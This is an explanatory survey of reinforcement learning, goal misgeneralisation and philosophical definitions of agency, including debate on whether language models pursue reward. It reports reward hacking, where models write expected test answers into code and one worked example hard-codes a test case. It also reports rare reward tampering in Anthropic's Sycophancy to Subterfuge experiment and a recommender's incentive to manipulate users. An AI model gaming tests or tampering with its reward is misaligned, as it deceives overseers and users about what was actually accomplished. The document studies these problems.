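Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the red-object problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. Then they moved the coin to random places.

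The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than what the designers rewarded. This failure differs from one caused by a badly chosen reward, because the reward here was correct and the agent scored poorly on it.

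The researchers made the wall at the end passable in a variant of the game, to test whether the agent was aiming for the wall or just moving right. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the network's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value getting to the wall.

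Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected far more keys than it could use before opening the last chests.

Langosco and colleagues define a wrong goal by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule linking what the agent sees to what it does. If pursuit of a reward explains the path better and the agent still scores badly, its goal is wrong. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so whether the CoinRun agent has a goal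 of moving right is still a matter of judgement.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This change creates only a small difference in reward between an agent that seeks the coin and one that only runs right. If the agent that only runs right happens to hit a randomly placed coin a third of the time, its average reward is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 3.3, or about 9.87, while the agent that seeks the coin earns 10. With the coin always on the right, both would earn 10.

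Later experiments support this explanation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after further practice on the changed levels, without any reward there.

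These experiments confirm that an agent trained on the right reward can still learn the wrong goal. Because CoinRun gives agents no way to tamper with their score, the experiments don't rule out that some trained systems pursue reward itself.

Language models provide a harder test because they have read about reward before they are trained with it. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this. His argument assumed that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen, but a language model may have them from the start.

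Such models also exploit flaws in their training tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Some critics take this as proof that the models do pursue reward. In a later essay on TurnTrout, Turner replies that the term covers two different things. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem is gaming the specification. Pursuing the reward itself would mean tampering with it, for example by overwriting the program that computes the score. He finds a great deal of gaming, particularly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, and almost no tampering. He counts only 8 cases of tampering in 33,000 trials in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards altering its own reward function.

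This low rate is evidence against widespread tampering, but a model could still choose its ordinary actions for the sake of reward without touching the scoring program. Turner admits that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. A model that writes "to get a higher reward" in its reasoning may mean only that it wants to do well, or may be repeating a phrase from its training text. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models are trained on text that says clever AIs seek reward, and may come to behave that way. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. The prediction would fail if a system trained in the ordinary way tried to influence its reward signal and, across varied tasks, chose to get the reward without doing the task, rather than do the task without reward, more than 70% of the time.

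### A language-model agent as a reinforcement learner

A *language model* is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out some of what it writes, for example by opening a file or running a test. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the *context*, all the text the model receives as input. An action is the next token or a whole tool call. The tool's output is the observation, and an automatic checker can supply the reward.

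Suppose the task is to repair a function that should return the median of a list of numbers. The function sorts the list and returns the item at position n/2, rounded down and counting from zero, where n is the length of the list. This works for odd lengths, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

| Step | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the file | The code of the function | 0 |
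| 2 | Run the project's tests | Five pass; the one with 1, 2, 3, 4 fails | 0 |
| 3 | Change the code to average the two middle items when n is even | The file is saved | 0 |
| 4 | Run the tests again | All six pass | 0 |
| 5 | Report that the work is finished | None, because the episode ends | 1 if a separate set of hidden tests also passes |

After step 2, the state consists of the instructions, the code and the test results. This is a complete history, as in Hutter's formalism, but it may still leave out something that matters. If a colleague edits the same file between steps 3 and 4, the environment is partially observable, and the agent has to reopen the file to find out. In a long task, the surrounding program may replace older text in the context with a summary, which is a constructed state of the type Sutton and Barto describe in their last chapter.

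At step 3 the agent could instead add a line that returns 2.5 whenever the list is 1, 2, 3, 4. All six visible tests would pass, but on a hidden test with 2, 4, 6, 8 the code would return 6 instead of 5, and the reward would be 0. The hidden tests have to be somewhere the agent can't edit them, following Sutton and Barto's rule that reward must be computed outside the agent.

Designers can train a model by having it attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. If two of five attempts pass, the average reward is 0.4. Using this average as the baseline b in the policy-gradient formula gives R − b = 0.6 for each success and −0.4 for each failure. The update makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including those in useless detours, and the method relies on training on many other tasks to distinguish the tokens that helped. This is a crude solution to Minsky's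 credit-assignment problem. If all five attempts fail, R − b is zero for each one and the model learns nothing from them.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes one remedy for agents that search for information. The reward is a score for the quality of the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for how much of the needed information the agent found. Both scores range from 0 to 1. If all five answers are worthless but one attempt found half the information and the others found none, that attempt gets 0.125 and the others get 0, so the model can still learn from the group.

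With a weight of 0.25, a perfect answer always beats a worthless one, but answers closer in quality can change order. An answer of quality 0.5 with all the information scores 0.75, ahead of one of quality 0.6 with none. To choose the weight, the researchers checked how several values would have changed the ranking of 3,840 saved attempts. The score is the kind of weighted sum that Vamplew and colleagues criticise, and it rewards a subgoal of the type that Sutton and Barto warn against, though keeping the weight small limits the damage.

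### Where the fit is loose

Reward accounts for only part of what such an agent can do. Before it receives any reward, the model has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which is a form of imitation. Without this earlier training, learning from reward could hardly begin. If a tool call is 12 tokens long and the model picks each token at random from 100,000 possibilities, its chance of writing a particular call is 1 in 10⁶⁰. A model that has read a great deal of code may solve the median task on two attempts in five. Ding (2026) argues more generally, in the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, that prior knowledge lets an agent explore more sensibly and learn from fewer attempts.

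Another difference is that the agent usually receives no reward after training. When it repairs a real user's code, it has test results and perhaps a complaint, and has to act on what these usually meant during training. This is closer to Russell and Norvig's model, in which an outside observer can judge the agent by a performance measure that the agent never receives.

The network's weights are also usually fixed once the model is in use. According to *Two notions of a goal*, after deployment an agent with a training cut-off only optimises its actions, while a continual learner, such as a person, also goes on learning. The language-model agent can still adapt within a task. The failed test at step 2 changes what it does at step 3 because the result is in its context. Silver and Sutton explicitly count such adaptation as a way for a reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn.

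Fixed weights are consistent with the model, since AIXI's equation never changes either, and AIXI learns only because its history grows. The practical difference is that AIXI keeps its whole history, whereas a language-model agent that has repaired a thousand functions for a company may begin the next job there with no record of that work except what somebody has saved in its notes.

### The dispute over learning from experience

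In April 2025, Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI had relied on human data for too long. The best of that data was running out, they wrote, and new theorems and inventions are not in it. They expected the next agents to differ from existing ones in four ways:

- They would live in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations.
- They would act on the world through sensors and tools as well as through dialogue.
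- Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions.
- They would plan in terms of those consequences, and not only by imitating human reasoning.

The third change matters most for reward design. Human raters often judge a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert might reject an unusual cake recipe on sight, and a model trained on such judgements can't discover a good recipe that experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton prefer a *grounded* reward, such as a report from someone who has eaten the cake. They suggest that a second neural network choose and combine grounded signals to suit a user's request, such as "improve my fitness", and that the user's feedback correct this choice over time. An agent could still exploit such a reward. If it were rewarded for a low resting heart rate, for example, it might lower the rate in ways that harm the user's health.

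In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton went further and denied that language models have goals at all. He argued that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world. It also gives a model no standard for what is right to say, he said, since the training text only records what people said. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against the results. Sutton added that an unexpected reply doesn't surprise a language model in use, in the sense that it doesn't change the model's weights.

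Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from reward. He added that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. He also argued that a model adapts to what it has found when it abandons a failing approach halfway through a calculation, even if its weights stay the same.

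Sutton conceded part of the point about mathematics, where a system can have "a goal to find the proof". He considered this a special case because mathematics consists of working out the consequences of given assumptions, while the physical world has to be learned from experience. He also conceded that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and adding experience. But he objected that in earlier cases, researchers who began with human knowledge became attached to it, and others with more scalable methods overtook them.

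They disagreed about children as well. Sutton sees infants trying things out, with no examples of the right muscle movements to copy. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but called copying a small addition to trial-and-error learning. The size of that addition matters a great deal to engineers, because it may include most of what separates people from squirrels.

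About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) returned to the argument and described imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. This is formally correct, since one can reward a model for each correct prediction, as Hutter did with sequences of bits. But it does not answer Sutton's complaint that the model's predictions have no effect on the text. Patel's comparison with fossil fuels, quoted in a transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, is more persuasive. Fossil fuels will run out, but civilisation did not reach a dead end by using them. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors that learn the way Sutton wants.

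One reader, commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, objected to Sutton's use of McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The reader argued that the goals need not be the agent's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. Sutton himself had earlier held that a system has a goal when this is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On that view, it is difficult to deny that an agent repairing code has a goal. Sutton's denial that language models have goals is most convincing for a model that has only learned to predict text. It is much weaker for a model trained further on a checker's verdicts, because these supply the standard of right and wrong that Sutton finds missing.

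Sutton's objection about continual learning remains. He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and the two founders argue that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent must always keep updating its approximations.

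### Rewards that a program can check

Mathematics and programming suit reward training because a computer can check the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated 100 million more by working with a program that verifies each step, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

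The Chinese company DeepSeek found something similar with ordinary written mathematics. In January 2025 it reported on R1-Zero, a language model it had trained further by rewarding correct final answers and the right format, with no worked examples at that stage. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion that the right incentives were enough for the model to develop "advanced problem-solving strategies" by itself. The starting score matters as much as the final one, because a model that had never read any mathematics would have scored zero and had nothing to build on.

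As of late 2026, language-model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is far better evidence for training on reward than success at any board game, because the agents work with ordinary tools on problems whose solutions nobody knew. It also counts against the prediction that systems starting from human text can't go beyond it. The agents complete long pieces of work even though their weights are fixed and their context is limited.

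But these successes come from imitation and reward together, so they don't show how much reward could achieve alone. They are also clearest where a program can check the answer. A reward for good advice or a well-chosen research question is much harder to compute, and a mistake in that reward is harder to notice than a failed test.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now trains agents by reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. If such an agent became generally capable, it would provide the direct evidence that was missing from *Reward is enough* in 2021. Language-model agents can't provide that evidence, however capable they become, because they are first trained on human writing.

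## Whether a reinforcement learner is an agent, 2022 to 2026

Researchers in reinforcement learning call any system that learns from reward an agent, usually without asking whether the term is justified. Russell and Norvig treated the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, so they could apply it even to a clock. Several philosophers and computer scientists have since looked for a stricter definition that would count only some machines as agents.

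### Learning from what one's outputs lead to

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, as the usual terminology implies, but that systems trained on labelled examples are not.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. For Dretske, the pecking is an action because the bird learned the connection, and learned it partly because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and switches on the heating, but its designers made the connection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett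 objected that it is unclear why learning should matter more than design or evolution. Butlin grants Dretske that it does, without fully defending the claim.

His own objection is that Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training connected a pattern of activity in the network to the label "panda" because that pattern occurs with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's condition, but it performs a function, as a heart does, rather than pursuing a goal.

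AlexNet differs from a reinforcement learner because its training supplied the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner is not told the correct action, and its actions affect its next state. To do well, it has to reach states where more reward is available, which Q-learning does by passing credit for rewards back to the earlier actions that led to them.

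Butlin calls his proposal the *instrumental view*. On this view, an agent is something that produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and if it has the function of bringing about a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

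Under this definition, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. Suppose an engineer records everything the trained can-collecting robot does and uses the records as labelled examples to train a second robot, which then behaves identically. The copy has learned, and its outputs lead to later rewards, but its learning process only compared outputs with correct answers. Butlin concludes that the copy is not an agent. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

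Butlin supports this result by comparing reinforcement learners to hearts. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is why hearts persisted. Similarly, a reinforcement learner's actions can be judged by whether they lead to reward, because training kept the ones that led to more of it. By that standard, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed at its own goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues described it as succeeding at a different one. The two descriptions use "goal" in different senses, and Butlin says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind. He leaves for later the obvious test of his account, whether it classifies animals and plants correctly.

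### A thermostat, a Q-learning program and a chess program

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes two forms of agency. Reinforcement-learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for *minimal agency*. Those that also use a model of the environment for forward search, predicting the results of possible actions before choosing one, are capable of what he calls action for reasons.

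A thermostat has neither form of agency. A Q-learning program is a minimal agent, but it does not act for reasons in this sense, because it looks up the action with the highest estimated value without considering what will follow.

Under the 2022 paper's account, whether a chess program that plans is an agent depends on how it was made. If programmers supplied the rules and a formula for scoring positions, the program does not learn, and the paper denies that planning alone is enough for agency. AlphaZero also received the rules, but it learned from reward how to judge positions. It therefore qualifies as a minimal agent, and its search makes it a candidate for acting for reasons. Two chess programs could choose the same move after examining the same continuations, and only one would be acting for a reason. This is hard to accept if the reason for a move is what the program foresees. It makes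 more sense if what matters is whether the program uses knowledge it learned or knowledge its programmers gave it, which is the distinction Russell and Norvig meant by autonomy.

Other verdicts are surprising too. A program that learns which of ten levers gives the most reward is generally not an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, for the same reason that AlexNet is not. But a reinforcement learner remains an agent after engineers switch off its learning, because its outputs still come from the right kind of history.

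### Reward in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers have also used reinforcement learning to explain minds. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, argues that reward can help explain perception and motivation. Experiments suggest that the brain's reward system guides where people look and in what order. They also suggest that reward predicts what people attend to better than an object's position or conspicuousness does. Other experiments suggest that the brain values very different options on a common scale. For example, people value an offer of money less when the work required is more demanding.

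Haas also points out a difficulty in applying the model to animals. A designer provides a machine's reward, but an animal that eats an apple gets only the taste, and something inside the animal must turn that taste into a reward. Mechanisms that do this may have evolved. People may also set themselves goals, such as getting married, and treat progress towards them as rewarding. Haas assumes only that minds somehow assign rewards below the level of conscious thought.

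Sripada argues that no reinforcement learning agent can be truly morally responsible for what it does, because its reward function comes from a designer or from biology and learning cannot change it. He argues that adding a higher-order reward for choosing among reward functions only raises the same problem for the higher-order reward.

### A standard environment and no standard agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, identifies two unspoken assumptions in the field besides the reward hypothesis and proposes abandoning both. It calls one of them the *environment spotlight*, the focus on modelling environments that has left the field without a standard model of the agent. Q-learning is not such a model, because it is only one method an agent might use. Without a standard model, researchers struggle to say precisely what makes an agent "model-based" or "model-free",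 although a few definitions exist. Butlin's distinction between minimal agency and acting for reasons relies on the difference between model-based and model-free agents.

The other assumption is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. A program plays backgammon or Go until it plays well enough, then stops training. The MDP encourages this view because every finite MDP has an optimal policy to find.

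The assumption also affects the algorithms. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires step sizes that shrink over time. Suppose an action has always earned a reward of 1, and the robot estimates its immediate reward by averaging, so that the step size on the nth try is 1/n. If the reward drops to 0 after 1,000 tries, the estimate is still 0.5 after another 1,000. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below 0.01 within 44 tries of the drop, but it would keep fluctuating if the rewards were random. Shrinking step sizes therefore work better than a constant one when the environment stays the same, but worse when it changes.

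Abel and colleagues want researchers to study agents that keep adapting, but they do not say how to measure the progress of an agent that has no optimal policy to reach. Until someone finds a way, researchers who drop the assumption that an agent has such a policy to reach also lose the standard by which they now compare algorithms.

### Sutton's parts list

*Three Dogmas* cites several attempts to model the agent itself. Sutton proposes four components that he thinks many disciplines already recognise. For the can robot with the broken gauge, they would do the following:

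- *Perception* combines the latest observation and action with the previous *subjective state* to produce a new one, such as a 70% chance that the battery is high.
- The *reactive policy* quickly turns this state into an action.
- The *value function* gives a quick estimate of how much reward will follow.
- The *transition model* predicts which state each action would lead to.

The agent plans by using the transition model to predict the results of possible actions and the value function to evaluate them. It then changes its reactive policy to favour the actions with better results. Sutton avoids calling the transition model a world model, because much of an agent's knowledge about the world is in its perception. He compares the first three components to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and planning to the slower System 2.

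Sutton admits that few existing agents have all four components fully developed. Q-learning has no transition model, and many systems receive their state ready-made. His proposal is a useful plan for a complete agent, but it gives no way to tell whether a given system is an agent. A thermostat, for example, has simple perception and a simple policy, and the list does not settle whether two of the four components are enough.

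### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for agency based on a system's behaviour rather than its components. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

An online summary of *Discovering Agents* uses the example of a mouse on ice looking for cheese. Suppose the cheese is to the right, and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. If experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that can learn will switch after enough tries, but a clockwork mouse that always turns right will not. The experimenters can also break the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse was adapting in order to get the cheese, it should then stop responding to changes in the ice.

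The test is meant to catch mistakes in safety analysis. Researchers often draw a diagram of what influences what and use it to work out what a system has an incentive to do. One such analysis found that a proposed recommendation system had no incentive to manipulate its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that under another plausible reading of the same diagram, the system did adapt to how its recommendations changed users.

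If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by this test. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that a reinforcement learner's training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. The table compares this test with Butlin's criteria.

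| System | Minimal agency | Acts for reasons | Passes the causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Only with its designers |
| Q-learning program in training | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same program with learning off | Yes | No | Only with its training |
| Chess program with supplied rules and scoring | No | No | Only if someone gives it the new rules |

Butlin disagrees most clearly with Kenton's team about a trained policy that no longer learns. Butlin counts it as an agent because of its past training, while under the team's causal test the answer depends on what it would do if the world changed. The causal test is more useful to someone worried about what a deployed system might do. A language-model agent with fixed weights is a mixed case because it can still adapt to what it reads during a task.

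In the LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that the test assumes a policy stays fixed during each episode, whereas a person can change policy after a single event. Another commenter asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A member of the team replies that the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers, and hopes to define "proper agents" that are agentic in themselves. The team member also says that the test is mainly useful for making arguments precise, and that nobody can yet run it as an automatic search for agents.

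### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues generalise this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They take four conditions for agency, mostly from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that applying each one requires a prior choice.

- An agent has a boundary. A neural network's random-number generator and early layers could be inside the agent or outside it, and the optimal policy can change depending on the answer.
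- It is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. But a causal model may identify an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing just that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all.
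- It adapts. A fixed policy gives different actions in different states, which counts as adapting if any change of output does. It also always gives the same action in the same state, which one could take as a failure to adapt.

Together these choices form a *reference frame*, and the paper concludes that a system has agency only relative to such a frame. This explains the disagreement about the trained policy, since the system adapts if the boundary includes the training process but not if it includes only the finished program.

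Even if agency depends on the frame, some answers are better than others. Once the frame is fixed, whether a system meets the conditions can be a matter of fact. Some frames are also more useful than others. Crediting a rock with goals, for example, adds nothing to what we can predict from its weight and the slope of the hill. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary but then, following Dennett, suggest selecting frames by how well they predict and explain. If that principle works, the choice is less arbitrary than they imply. They describe their case as purely philosophical and give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof.

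### What a general agent must know

Researchers can also ask what a competent agent has to know without first defining an agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent needs an internal model of the world if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. For such agents, the result contradicts Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world because the world is its own best model.

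The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

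The agent can be far from perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, when the can robot searches on a low battery, the charge stays low with probability 0.6. Someone who does not know this number gives an optimal agent a goal that covers ten such searches. The agent must commit to one of two outcomes, either that the charge stays low at most r times or that it stays low more than r times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs.

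When r is 5, the chances are 37% for "at most" and 63% for "more than", so the agent chooses "more than". When r is 6, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it switches to "at most". A switch at 6 means the hidden probability is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 searches, the switch comes at 60, which narrows the range to 0.595–0.605.

An agent that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late, so its policy gives a less accurate estimate. For P = 0.6 and a depth of 101, the bound on the error is 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.22 for one that succeeds a tenth as often. If the weaker agent keeps the same relative success rate at a depth of 10,001, its bound falls to 0.02. So an agent that even occasionally completes very long tasks must have an accurate model.

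The guarantee is weak for rare events. If one search in 1,000 sets the battery on fire, the bound at a depth of 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability of a fire. An agent could therefore be good at such goals and know almost nothing about the risk of fire.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals all depend only on the next step, don't need a model of their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every such goal and still reveal nothing definite about the environment's transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and it would choose the same action whether the chances were 0.6 against 0.3 or 0.9 against 0.1.

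Richens and colleagues trained agents on varying amounts of random experience in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The models recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests that the result does not require agents to have some success at every goal, at least in a small artificial environment.

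Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true only in the sense that a sufficiently general agent's policy will contain a model, even if its designers trained it without giving it a separate one. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses this model to plan, so a general agent need not meet Butlin's condition for acting for reasons.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the goals in the theorem are unnatural. Succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities, so it is less surprising that the agent's choices reveal a model. The assumption that the agent sees the full state matters less now that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents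 that do not.

A Q-learning program learns to maximize a single reward, so the theorem does not apply to it. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an optimal policy for one reward function reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. They assume that all environments are equally likely beforehand and that the reward varies between states. By symmetry, each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal provides n log₂ m bits of information, the same number needed to write down the policy. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. A program can therefore act optimally for one reward while its policy contains only a small part of a world model.
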